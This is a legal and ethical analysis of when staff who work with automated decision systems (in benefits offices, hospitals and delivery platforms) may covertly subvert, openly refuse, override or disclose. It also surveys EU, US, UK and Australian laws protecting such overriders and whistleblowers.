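### Conditions for acting in secret

The argument for secrecy holds only if the directive threatens grave and irreversible harm, its wrongness is plain to people who don't share the official's politics, and no manager, court, regulator or reporter could stop it in time. Finding these channels slow or unsympathetic is not enough, since most people who lose an internal argument feel that the channels have failed.

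For covert subversion to be justified, the secrecy itself must also protect the victims, either because acting openly would reveal them or because an official who refused openly would be replaced by someone who would almost certainly carry out the harm. An official who keeps quiet only to save her own job may have an excuse, but she hasn't justified deceiving everyone who relies on her work.

The interference should be as small as possible and shouldn't put other people at comparable risk. A nurse who falsifies a drug chart fails this condition in almost any hospital, because her colleagues will act on the chart. An official also has to be willing to account for what she did once it is safe. That doesn't make up for the fact that others had no chance to correct her at the time, but someone who expects never to explain herself has less reason to check whether she is right.

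An official needs more certainty to subvert a directive covertly than to refuse it openly. A supervisor can overrule a mistaken refusal the same afternoon, but an error she makes covertly may stay in the files for years.

### An ordinary benefits office

The officer who has payslips proving that an averaged debt is false might think about altering the claimant's file so that the system drops it. The debt could do serious harm, but she can refuse to approve it, put the payslips on record and tell the claimant how to appeal. None of this endangers the claimant, who already knows that the agency is pursuing her, so secrecy would give her no further protection.

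Secretly altering the entry could even make the claimant's position worse. If an auditor later finds the change, the agency may suspect her of arranging it, and she never agreed to take that risk. An honest note that the payslips disprove the debt would help her in any later dispute.

Robodebt is a hard case for a rule against covert subversion, because officials objected through the proper channels for years and the debts kept coming. An officer who had quietly cancelled 40 false debts would have spared 40 people distress, and it would be harsh to condemn her. But she would also have left files showing 40 debts settled with no sign of a fault, and the scheme ended because recipients disputed their debts in court. Once her managers had failed to act, she could have gone to an outside body or leaked the evidence, which might have helped people whose files she never saw.

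The case is easier when she thinks a risk score is worthless. If the agency leaves the decision to her, she may disregard the score, but she should note in the file that she did. Otherwise her managers may count her decisions as evidence that the score works, and a later version of the system may learn from them.

Secrecy occasionally protects someone, even in an ordinary office. Suppose a woman who has fled a violent partner applies for benefits, and a clerk learns that he works at the agency and can open her file. A note in the file explaining why her address is missing would warn him. The clerk should ask a manager he has no access to for permission to keep the address elsewhere, so that the agency knows about the arrangement but he doesn't. If the clerk can't reach anyone before he could open the file, she would be justified in leaving the address out for a day and telling that manager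 as soon as she can.

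## Which laws protect staff who override or refuse?

An officer who openly refuses to approve a false debt, instead of quietly altering the file, risks punishment by her managers. Many laws now require institutions to have someone who can overrule an automated decision system, but far fewer forbid them to dismiss that person for doing so.

Oversight rules are mainly meant to protect patients and claimants, and a regulator usually enforces them against the institution. Rules against retaliation give staff their own claim, for example to compensation or their old job. If only an oversight rule applied, a hospital could dismiss a nurse for overriding an alert, give her duties to a colleague who follows the alerts, and still show a regulator that a nurse makes the final decision.

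### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the best-known oversight rules. Article 14 requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and decide in a particular case to disregard, override or reverse the output. Article 26 requires institutions that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. High-risk uses include deciding who gets public benefits, who gets hired or dismissed, and how an employer allocates work. The Act does not cover military systems.

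Neither article forbids employers from disciplining an overseer for overriding the system. If a benefits agency dismissed an officer because she had reversed too many fraud scores, she could argue that it had never really given her the authority Article 26 requires. A regulator might agree, and might fine the agency if national law allows fines against public bodies. But she would have to rely on national employment law to get her job back.

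The EU had planned to apply both articles from August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety rules. The later date will probably apply to software that a hospital buys as a medical device.

### Overseers at platform companies

The EU's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), goes further for companies that organise work through apps. It requires them to have enough staff to oversee automated decisions about couriers, drivers and other workers. Under Article 10, these staff must have the competence, training and authority to do this, "including for overriding automated decisions". The same paragraph protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment "where they exercise their functions". So a platform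 can't lawfully demote a supervisor for restoring the account of a courier its software had flagged.

The protection covers people the company has put in charge of oversight, so it probably doesn't cover an engineer who reinstates an account on his own initiative. Article 11 also requires platforms to appoint contact people who can explain automated decisions to workers. They too must have competence, training and authority, but the article doesn't repeat the protection from dismissal. A contact person who was fired for telling a courier that the software was wrong might have to show that she was also doing oversight work to be protected.

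Overseers may also find their cases harder to prove than couriers do. Under Article 23, if a courier presents facts suggesting that a platform dismissed him for using his rights, the platform must prove that it had another reason. That rule covers people who perform platform work, and an overseer on the office payroll doesn't clearly qualify. She can ask a court to order the platform to hand over evidence, but she may have to prove the platform's motive herself.

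Most overseers can't yet use Article 10. An EU directive sets out what national laws must achieve, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass them. Human Rights Watch (2026) found that by late November only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so. Eight countries, including Germany, hadn't published a draft. On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", The Brussels Times reported.

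Under the EU court's case law, an employee can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. A German supervisor could ask a German court to interpret existing law in line with the directive, as far as the wording allows, or could sue the German state for her losses. Both routes are slow and uncertain. The Commission can also sue a government that is late in implementing a directive. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing the earlier whistleblower directive, but the fine went to the EU, not to the employees who had gone without protection. According to Human Rights Watch, some governments may be waiting in the hope that the EU will weaken the platform directive, since employers' groups have already asked the Commission to rewrite parts of it.

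Employees in ordinary workplaces may eventually gain some protection from the Quality Jobs Act, which the European Commission's work programme scheduled for the last quarter of 2026. The Commission has consulted employers and unions on whether it should regulate algorithmic management. A proposal gives staff no rights until the European Parliament and national governments adopt it, and if it is a directive, each country will also have to pass its own law.

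### California's new laws

California's legislature addressed oversight and retaliation in separate bills. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one bill preserving clinicians' judgement and another limiting dismissal by software, but vetoed one that would have protected health workers who override automated systems. Unions got seven of the nine AI bills they had pushed for, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026).

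The clinical-judgement law, AB 1979, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices must take reasonable steps to preserve licensed professionals' ability to use their own judgement when a clinical decision support system informs a patient's care. These systems include AI that makes predictions or recommendations about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care, so the law would cover Hart's sepsis alert. It also bars these institutions from letting AI independently perform clinical work that requires a licence. National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026) notes that several other states have similar rules on professional judgement.

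Professional licensing boards enforce AB 1979. They can discipline licence-holders and ask a court to stop unlicensed practice, but they don't decide whether a hospital should reinstate a dismissed nurse. The nurse could argue that a hospital that punishes overrides isn't taking reasonable steps to preserve its staff's judgement. No court has yet had the chance to consider that argument.

SB 947, the ban on disciplining or dismissing staff solely by software, takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers most private and public employers. If an employer relies primarily on an automated decision system, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer must tell the employee that this happened. Summaries differ on what the person must review. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) refers to other evidence, such as personnel files and supervisors' reviews. The National Law Review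 (2026) reports that the reviewer may instead use the same data the software used. If that is right, errors in the data could lead the reviewer to corroborate a wrong decision.

Newsom had vetoed an earlier version in 2025 because he thought its rules too broad, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). The state's chamber of commerce made the same complaint about SB 947. But the law's remedies are modest, and an employee can't sue under it for lost wages or distress. The state's labour commissioner and public prosecutors mostly enforce it, and an employee who sues on the state's behalf can recover penalties of $500 per violation.

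SB 947 protects people whom a system manages, so it only indirectly helps staff who override one. Suppose a hospital's software scores nurses on how often they follow alerts, and a nurse gets a low score because she often overrides them for good reasons. The hospital couldn't dismiss her on that score alone, but it could if a manager read her file and agreed with the score. A manager who refuses to corroborate an unjustified dismissal isn't clearly protected unless she also alleges that the employer is breaking the law.

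### The dispute over AB 2575

The bill Newsom vetoed would have protected health workers more directly. Its author, Assembly member Liz Ortega, told Capitol Weekly (*AB 2575*) that nurses' managers expected them to follow AI outputs, which put the nurses in a "double bind". They get the blame if they follow a wrong output and risk retaliation if they override it. The bill addressed blame and retaliation separately.

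GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) reproduces the bill's final text, which barred employers from punishing workers who provide direct patient care "based solely on" their overriding or relying on a clinical decision support system. Workers still had to meet the standard of care, stay within their licence and follow their employer's written procedures, except any procedure that required them to accept the system's output. Without that exception, a hospital could have forbidden overrides in a written policy and then disciplined nurses for breaching it.

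The exception would still have left some hard cases. The protocol in Hart's hospital paired a sepsis alert with fluids. A nurse could call it a rule that made her defer to software, while the hospital could call it an ordinary treatment protocol that happened to start with an alert. The labour commissioner, who would have handled complaints, would have had to decide which description fit.

The bill would have limited companies' ability to blame staff when an injured patient sues. If software recommends a dangerous dose and a nurse gives it, the software company can argue that it owes nothing because her failure to override was a superseding cause, meaning a later event that breaks the legal link between an earlier mistake and the injury. The bill would have barred that argument for anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the system. The company could still have argued that the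 nurse shared the fault, so a jury might have put 30% of it on her and 70% on the company. The bill also did not change the ordinary malpractice rules for lawsuits against licensed clinicians.

California already bars defendants from arguing that AI caused the harm autonomously. But with AB 2575 vetoed, a company there can still try to put all the blame on the nurse, the position Elish described as a moral crumple zone.

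Supporters also cited nurses' professional duties. Carmen Comsti of the California Nurses Association, which co-sponsored the bill, told Capitol Weekly that nurses have a duty to speak up when they think something will harm a patient. She added that nurses often can't check an AI tool because they don't know what information went into it. That is a reason to let nurses act on what they see, but it doesn't show that their judgement is usually better than the tool's.

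Hospitals, the state medical association and the chamber of commerce opposed the bill. The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026) told senators that the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override without review, and would expose a hospital to liability for correcting a clinician's error through peer review or discipline. The association's earlier *Urge Senators to Oppose Assembly Bill 2575* (2026) argued that clinicians already have full authority over care decisions.

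The concern about peer review is serious. Most of the bail judges in the earlier research did worse when they overrode their algorithm, and some nurses will also override badly. A hospital has to be able to retrain or remove a nurse who keeps ignoring valid alerts. But the final text allowed this if the nurse had fallen below the standard of care. The association's two arguments are also in some tension. If clinicians have full authority to depart from the software, a rule against punishing them for doing so should place little burden on hospitals beyond the expense of defending complaints.

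Some of the opposition was to provisions that legislators later removed. The hospitals' letter of 18 August criticised a duty to give staff detailed information about each system, and state agencies had estimated costs of several million dollars a year, partly for checking compliance. Legislators amended the bill three more times that month, and the version they passed did not include this duty. Sarah Rahman, a doctor who manages clinical software at an Oakland hospital and supported the bill's intent, had worried that the bill treated low-risk tools, such as those that write up notes, like high-risk ones.

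According to Holland & Knight, Newsom vetoed the bill because he thought the "solely based on" standard was impractical and didn't think the labour commissioner had the medical expertise to judge standards of care. He praised the bill's aims and invited the legislature to try again. The physician Azra Bihorac points out in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) that Newsom's veto message didn't discuss the clause on superseding causes, so his view of that half of the bill is unknown.

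The word "solely" in AB 2575 was a weakness, though it hurt nurses more than hospitals, because an employer can usually find a second reason to fire someone. Amber Lynch, the naviHealth therapist, said the company fired her for missing targets and for filing documents late. Under AB 2575, a nurse fired for an override and a late chart might have lost her case even if nobody at the hospital had cared about the chart.

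Newsom's point about expertise is stronger, because a hospital would often answer a complaint by saying that the override was bad care. The bill excused the commissioner from settling that question, but without settling it she might struggle to tell a genuine reason from a pretext. She could sometimes compare cases instead. Suppose ten nurses overrode an alert, ten followed one, and all 20 patients got worse. If the hospital disciplined eight of the nurses who overrode and only one of those who followed, it was probably punishing overrides, whatever the quality of care. Few hospitals would have so many similar cases, however. A new bill could let the commissioner ask the nursing or medical board for an opinion on care and then decide the employer's motive herself, as labour officials routinely do.

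### The federal Right to Override Act

Two US senators, Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal, introduced a broader bill in October 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025) would require health employers to let professionals promptly override an output if they judge this appropriate for the patient. Employers couldn't punish a professional "because" she had overridden an output. The bill omits the word "solely", so a hospital couldn't escape this ban merely by citing a late chart as a second reason. Forbidden punishments would include worse shifts and poor performance reviews. Penalties could reach $76,987 per violation, or ten times that for repeat violations.

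The bill would also cover professionals who make coverage decisions for health insurers, so the naviHealth case managers who were nurses or therapists might have had a claim if the company had disciplined them for recommending longer stays than nH Predict forecast. AB 2575 wouldn't have helped them because they didn't provide direct patient care.

Employers would have to set up a committee, with at least as many ordinary staff as managers, to review how the systems are used. They could study how well a system performs but generally couldn't share data on how often a particular professional overrides it. This would stop a manager from circulating a ranking of nurses by how often they override the system, but it might also make it harder to notice a nurse whose overrides are usually wrong, or one who overrides more often for white patients than for Black ones.

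The Senate sent the bill to its health committee. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### Refusing to break the law

Most staff have to rely on older laws that have nothing to do with AI. By default, a private employer in most of the United States can dismiss someone for any reason the law doesn't specifically forbid. The oldest exception protects people who refuse to commit a crime, and states differ on how far it extends.

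Texas has one of the narrowest versions of this protection. In *Sabine Pilot Service v. Hauck* (1985), a deckhand said his employer had fired him for refusing to pump a boat's bilges into the water. The state's supreme court allowed him to sue, but only if his refusal to commit a crime was the sole reason for his dismissal. California's Labor Code is broader and protects an employee who refuses to take part in something that would break a state or federal statute or regulation. A claims handler there could refuse to issue a denial that plainly breached insurance regulations, even if issuing it would not be a crime.

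The Follow the Rules Act of 2017 protects federal employees who refuse orders that would require them to break a statute, rule or regulation. Congress passed it after a court ruled in 2016 that existing law protected only refusals to break a statute. In that case, State Department official Timothy Rainey had refused to tell a contractor to rehire a subcontractor because he thought the order broke federal purchasing regulations.

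The extension helps people who work with automated systems, because regulations often set the detailed conditions for a benefit or a medical payment. But the Act protects someone who refuses an order that would require her to break the law, so an official who is wrong about the law may have no protection. She'll rarely get a ruling before she has to decide whether to refuse.

Nurses sometimes also have a right to refuse conduct that would breach their professional rules. Texas's general exception is narrow, but the state forbids employers to punish a nurse for refusing to do something that would violate its nursing law or give grounds for reporting her to the nursing board, provided she gives that reason when she refuses. A Texas nurse in Hart's position should therefore say that the fluids would endanger a dialysis patient and that giving them would breach her duties, not just that she disagrees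 with the alert.

In Britain, employees with enough service can challenge an unfair dismissal, and a dismissal for refusing an unlawful instruction will often be unfair. In *Morrish v Henlys* (1973), a driver won after his employer dismissed him for objecting to false entries in its fuel records. The case is a useful precedent for a clerk whose manager wants them to record a review that never took place.

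### Dangerous work and acting together

American safety rules let an employee refuse a task if she believes in good faith that it could kill or seriously injure her, a reasonable person would agree, there is no time to call an inspector, and she has asked the employer to fix the danger if she could. The Supreme Court upheld this rule in 1980 in a case about two Whirlpool workers who had refused to walk on a wire-mesh screen that a colleague had fallen through to his death less than two weeks earlier. An employee punished for such a refusal has only 30 days to complain.

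A warehouse worker could use the rule if a system directed her under an unstable stack of pallets. A high picking target would rarely qualify, because the injuries it causes usually build up over months. The rule also does not help a nurse who refuses a directive because it would endanger a patient, since the danger has to be to the employee.

British law is more generous here. The Employment Rights Act 1996 makes it automatically unfair to dismiss an employee, regardless of length of service, for taking appropriate steps to protect herself "or other persons" from a danger she reasonably believes is serious and imminent. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), an appeal tribunal held that "other persons" can include the public, so a chef who refused to cook chicken he thought unfit to eat could bring a claim. A nurse who refuses to give a dialysis patient a large volume of fluid has at least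 as good an argument. Tribunals judge an employee's steps by what she knew and what advice was available at the time, and she loses the protection if those steps were so negligent that a reasonable employer might have dismissed her.

Staff may be safer if they refuse together. The National Labor Relations Act protects most US private-sector employees, whether or not they have a union, when they act jointly to improve their working conditions. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled that it protected seven machinists who had walked out of a freezing workshop. Drivers who are employees could similarly refuse, as a group, to accept routes that leave them no time for breaks.

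However, the statute excludes public employees, independent contractors and supervisors, and a charge nurse who directs other nurses may count as a supervisor. It also protects staff less reliably when they act for others. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board held that nurses who had reported excessive heat in a nursing home weren't protected, because they had acted for the residents and not for themselves as employees. The Board's interpretation shifts as presidents appoint new members, but nurses who object to an alert system would still be wise to mention any extra work the false alarms cause them.

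### Refusals of conscience

Some laws protect people who refuse a directive because of their convictions, even if it is lawful and safe. American employers must accommodate an employee's religious practice unless this would cause undue hardship. In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), which concerned a postal worker who wouldn't deliver parcels on Sundays, the Supreme Court ruled that the employer must show a substantial burden on its business as a whole. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission counts moral beliefs as religious if the person holds them as strongly as others hold traditional religious views. A large defence contractor might therefore have to move a pacifist engineer off targeting software if it had other work for him, while a company of six people might not.

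British equality law protects philosophical beliefs too. In *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), an appeal tribunal accepted that a belief in a moral duty to act on climate change could qualify, but it excluded opinions based on the present state of information. A caseworker who thinks a fraud score is inaccurate holds such an opinion, since a better test could change her mind. If she believed that no machine should ever judge a person, that belief might be protected, although her employer could still restrict how she acted on it for good enough reasons.

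Laws that give health workers a firm right to refuse usually name particular procedures, especially abortion, and courts may read them narrowly. In *Greater Glasgow Health Board v Doogan* (2014), two Catholic midwives who coordinated a labour ward asked not to supervise staff carrying out abortions. The UK Supreme Court held that the right to refuse covered only people who took part in the procedure hands-on. If legislators wrote a similar right for automated decisions, the same reading would protect the clerk who signs a denial but not the analyst who maintains the threshold that triggers it.

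Belief-based protection therefore suits someone who objects to working with a system at all. A nurse who found a catheter instead needs protection on the ground that she may have been right about the patient.

### A nurse, a platform supervisor and a benefits officer

Which of these rules helps depends heavily on the job and the place.

| Worker | Who must be able to override | Best protection if she is punished | Largest gap |
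|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse in California | Licensed staff, under AB 1979 from January 2027 | Labor Code, if following the output would have broken a law or regulation | No specific protection for an override that was good care but not legally required |
| Delivery-platform supervisor in the EU | Appointed overseers, under the Platform Work Directive | The directive's ban on dismissal and discipline | Most countries haven't passed the national law |
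| Benefits officer in a US federal agency | Depends on the agency's own rules | Follow the Rules Act | The order must actually conflict with a law, rule or regulation |

Suppose that in March 2027 a Californian nurse declines to give fluids to a dialysis patient, as Hart did in Nevada, and the hospital suspends her. AB 1979 supports her claim that the decision was a matter for clinical judgement, but she needs another law to challenge the suspension. California's nursing regulations require her to act as her patient's advocate, so she could argue that giving the fluids would have broken them. Her case is good because she can point to the catheter. If she had refused on a hunch that turned out to be right, she would find it much harder to identify a rule that the directive broke. She might then have a better case in England, where she would have to show that she reasonably believed there was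 a serious and imminent danger, but not that the instruction was illegal.

The platform supervisor reviews accounts that software has flagged for closure. She reopens 30 in a month, and her manager removes her from the job for being too lenient. If she works in Milan, she can rely on the Italian law that implements the directive, provided it reproduces the protection in Article 10. If she works in Berlin, she has to use general German employment law, which requires larger employers to justify a dismissal but doesn't mention overseers. In Los Angeles she would have very little protection. SB 947 exempts gig workers, so it wouldn't require a person to corroborate the closures of most couriers' accounts. The labour statute would probably exclude her because she is a supervisor. The law would protect her if she refused to close an account for an illegal reason, such as the courier's race, but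 not if she refused because the software had misread his location.

Even in Milan, the platform could argue that it removed her for reopening the accounts of couriers who had in fact committed fraud. She should record the fact that led her to reopen each account, so that a court could see whether she was doing the job the directive protects or simply disliked closing accounts.

The benefits officer has payslips that disprove a debt, and her supervisor orders her to approve it anyway. If she works for a US federal agency and the governing statute bases benefits on actual earnings, the Follow the Rules Act protects her refusal because the order would require her to break the law. Many American benefits staff work for state agencies instead, and would have to look to their own state's law. A British officer would have an ordinary unfair dismissal claim, but couldn't easily use the rule on serious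 and imminent danger, since a false debt doesn't usually pose an immediate threat to anyone's safety.

Australian public servants have to follow directions only if they are "lawful and reasonable", so Colleen Taylor and her colleagues had no duty to obey an unlawful one. But an officer who refused to raise an averaged debt in May 2017 would have struggled to show that the order was unlawful, because the Ombudsman had just accepted the scheme. She would have had the strongest case if payslips disproved the debt and she attached them, with the relevant section of the Act, to a written refusal.

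## Which laws protect staff who disclose?

An officer who attaches payslips to her written refusal has also reported that the system is producing false debts. A whistleblower law may protect her for that report even where nothing protects the refusal. Most of these laws date from before institutions used much AI, and few mention software.

### What the laws have in common

Whistleblower laws usually set three conditions. The information must concern a listed kind of wrongdoing, most often a breach of another law. The person disclosing it must reasonably believe it is true. She must give it to a recipient the law approves, such as a manager or a regulator, and only sometimes a reporter. If she meets these conditions and her employer retaliates, she can claim a remedy such as compensation or getting her old job back.

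An officer's belief in what she reports has to be reasonable, but it needn't be correct. Suppose she finds four false debts in 20 files and reports that the system is miscalculating. If an audit later traces all four to a colleague's typing errors, she normally keeps her protection. The other conditions are stricter. An officer who sends a newspaper accurate proof that a score delays thousands of honest claims may have no protection, because the delays are legal or because she should have tried a regulator first.

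### The EU's order of reporting

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually known as the Whistleblower Directive, protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas, including product safety, public health and personal data. It covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. The list omits national benefits law, so the directive wouldn't protect someone reporting a scheme whose only fault was the one Social Services lawyers found in Robodebt. Governments may extend the protection. The Dutch law, for example, also covers some other threats to the public interest.

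Staff may report to their own institution or go straight to a regulator. Governments must encourage staff to try the institution first if it can deal with the problem and they don't fear retaliation, but the directive doesn't require staff to do so. The institution has seven days to acknowledge a report and another three months to reply. A regulator has three months to reply, or six in justified cases.

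The rules for going public are stricter. The directive protects a person who goes public if a regulator has failed to take appropriate action in time. It also protects her if she reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, or that going to a regulator would risk retaliation or probably achieve nothing. Someone who reports to her institution and then to a regulator could therefore wait about nine months before she can safely speak to a reporter. An official who had written only to her own department, as Colleen Taylor had, would normally have to try a regulator before going public.

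Once an employee shows that she reported a breach and then suffered a detriment, the employer must prove that it had a proper reason for the treatment. It is unclear whether this rule helps overseers at platform companies who are dismissed for overriding software. A platform supervisor who keeps reopening accounts because the software misreads couriers' locations should therefore also report the fault, since inaccurate personal data can breach EU data protection law.

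Staff aren't liable for how they obtained the information unless they committed a separate crime to get it. A caseworker who copies a scoring manual against office policy is probably safe, but one who breaks into a colleague's account is not.

### Reporting breaches of the AI Act

Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the EU Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Commission clarified that protection against retaliation would not apply automatically to such reports until 2 August 2026. That date has passed, but artificialintelligenceact.eu had warned that some member states might be late in changing their laws. Employees of private companies have to rely on those national laws, so they should check them before reporting.

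The EU has postponed its rules on high-risk systems, which may also leave some disclosures unprotected. If a benefits agency gives its overseers no real authority in December 2026, it won't be breaching Article 26, which doesn't apply to it until December 2027. The directive protects reports of breaches that are "very likely to occur", but it is unclear whether this includes a breach of a duty that doesn't apply yet. Staff are more clearly protected if they report something the Act already bans, such as most software that infers employees' emotions at work.

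The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces parts of the AI Act, opened a reporting channel in November 2025. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people report anonymously in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. It is for people with a professional connection to companies that provide general-purpose AI models, or other AI systems the office supervises. Another Commission page also mentions people connected to deployers, the institutions that use AI systems. The office supervises only some systems, so a nurse with evidence about her hospital's sepsis alert would usually need to report to a national regulator. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* describes a separate complaint form that is open to anyone.

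### Human rights law and a leaked scoring rule

Staff in the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, which include Britain, can also invoke the right to freedom of expression in the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), a press officer at the prosecutor general's office had lost his job for giving a newspaper letters that suggested politicians were interfering in a criminal case. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour and set out six criteria for such disclosures: whether the person had another effective way to report, how much the information served the public interest, whether it was authentic, how much the disclosure harmed the employer, whether the person acted in good faith, and how severe the punishment was.

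In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights refined these criteria. Raphaël Halet worked for the accountancy firm PwC and gave a journalist 14 tax returns of multinational companies and two covering letters. PwC dismissed him and a court fined him €1,000. Luxembourg's appeal judges thought that his documents added little, because another PwC employee had already leaked 45,000 pages, and that the harm to PwC outweighed the public interest. The European judges disagreed by 12 votes to 5.

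In Halet v Luxembourg, the European Court of Human Rights held that information about unlawful acts carries the most weight, followed by acts that are lawful but reprehensible, and then by matters that spark a public debate about whether there is any harm. Judges must weigh this against all the harm a disclosure does, including harm to clients and to the public interest in preventing theft. Halet could go straight to the media because the tax work of his employer, PwC, was lawful and part of its normal business, so he had no wrongdoing to report to his managers.

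Suppose a benefits agency's fraud score adds points for being a single parent and for speaking the national language poorly, and an officer gives a newspaper the list of factors. The language points may well amount to discrimination, while the single-parent points might be lawful but reprehensible. If a rule is lawful and senior managers approved it, the officer can argue that only publicity would have had any effect. If it is unlawful, the public interest in disclosure is stronger, but judges will be more likely to ask why she didn't first tell a manager or regulator.

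She should check that the list is the version in use, because judges forgive an honest mistake only if the person took care. A payment from the newspaper or a grudge against her manager would weaken her claim to good faith. The list might help a few dishonest claimants, but releasing it would do much less harm than releasing real case files or the exact amount above which the agency checks a claim. If the agency dismissed her or a prosecutor brought charges, a severe punishment would count in her favour. She would have a good case on these facts, but a much weaker one if she had also handed over the claimants' records used to train the scoring system.

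Four of the dissenting judges in Halet's case thought the category of information that sparks debate was so vague that it could cover almost anything, even a politician's bank balance. Their worry is reasonable, though the majority gave that category the least weight. Delay is the greater problem for staff. Halet gave the documents to the journalist in 2012 and won in 2023, when the court awarded him €15,000 in damages and €40,000 in costs.

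### American law

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects most civilian US federal employees who disclose what they reasonably believe is a breach of any law, rule or regulation, gross mismanagement, a gross waste of funds, an abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They may tell almost anyone, including a reporter, unless a statute specifically forbids the disclosure or an executive order requires secrecy.

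In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that an agency's own regulation isn't enough to forbid a disclosure. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, had told a reporter that the government planned to take marshals off some long flights to save money. His agency dismissed him under a regulation on sensitive security information. By the same reasoning, a benefits agency can't remove the Act's protection simply by marking a fraud score confidential.

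State and local employees often look to the constitutional right to free speech, but it protects them less than many people expect. Richard Ceballos, a deputy district attorney in Los Angeles, wrote a memo recommending that his office drop a case because a search warrant rested on serious misstatements. He said his superiors then punished him. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the First Amendment doesn't protect statements public employees make as part of their official duties.

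This hurts the staff who know most about a system. If a state agency employs an analyst to test its fraud score and demotes her for a memo about the score's errors, the First Amendment won't help her, because writing the memo was her job. A clerk who told a newspaper the same thing might have a case, if her interest in speaking outweighed the agency's interest in running smoothly. Justice Stevens, who dissented, thought it perverse to give employees a reason to speak publicly before they spoke to their superiors. The majority replied that an employer may control work it has commissioned, and that whistleblower statutes also protect employees. Congress later clarified that the federal statute covers reports employees make in the course of their duties, though an employee whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing has more to prove. Protection under state statutes varies.

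California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the best-known American law for AI whistleblowers, but it would protect almost none of the staff in this report. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that train AI models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main protection covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report breaches of the law, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, to managers, the state attorney general or federal authorities. A catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon. A scheme like Robodebt, which relied on simple division, would fall well outside the law.

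A nurse or claims handler in California can instead use the state's general whistleblower law. It protects reports of suspected breaches of the law to a government agency or a manager, whether or not reporting is part of the employee's job.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would reach further. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, it would cover people who deploy AI as well as those who develop it. It would protect them when they took a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. If their employer retaliated, they could get their job back and receive twice the pay they had lost. As of June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a page that tracks the bill, showed no action beyond the bill's referral to the Senate's health committee. Like the Right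 to Override Act, the bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

### British law

Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers from their first day in a job. The worker must reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing, including a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to anyone's health or safety, or an attempt to conceal any of these. Tribunals can award unlimited compensation.

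She can tell her employer on those terms alone. To tell a regulator, such as the Information Commissioner for personal data, she must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true. To tell a newspaper, she usually has to meet three further conditions: she isn't acting for personal gain; she has already told her employer or a regulator, or fears retaliation or a cover-up; and going to the press is reasonable in the circumstances.

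The UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects the disclosure but not everything a worker does to support it. In *Bolton School v Evans* (2006), a teacher broke into his school's computer network to show that it was insecure, and told the headmaster. The school gave him a warning, and the Court of Appeal held that this was for breaking in, not for reporting the weakness.

### Richard Boyle

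An Australian court made the same distinction in a harder case. Richard Boyle collected debts for the Australian Taxation Office in Adelaide. In 2017 he learned that managers had told staff to use harsher tactics against individuals and small businesses, including orders that made banks hand over customers' money. He complained inside the office, then to the tax ombudsman, and in 2018 to reporters. His complaint was about instructions from people, but anyone trying to prove that software is at fault will face the same difficulty with evidence.

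To support his complaint, Boyle had photographed taxpayers' information and secretly recorded conversations with colleagues. After complaining inside the office, he allegedly uploaded the photographs to an encrypted email account to share them with a lawyer. In January 2019 prosecutors charged him with 66 offences. He claimed immunity under Australia's Public Interest Disclosure Act 2013. Section 10, quoted in Mondaq's *Boyle is facing prison for correctly blowing the whistle*, frees someone who "makes a public interest disclosure" from civil, criminal and administrative liability for doing so.

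In March 2023 Judge Liesl Kudelka ruled that this immunity didn't extend to preparing a disclosure. The Court of Appeal agreed in June 2024. Ton's *'Investigating' not covered by whistleblower law* quotes Justice David Lovell, who reasoned that "making" a disclosure more naturally means communicating information than preparing it. He also thought the scheme could work without letting whistleblowers conduct their own investigations. Boyle argued that the upload was itself a protected disclosure to his lawyer, but the court found that it didn't meet the Act's definition. In November 2024 the High Court of Australia refused him permission to appeal again (*Boyle v Commonwealth Director of Public Prosecutions & Anor*, 2024).

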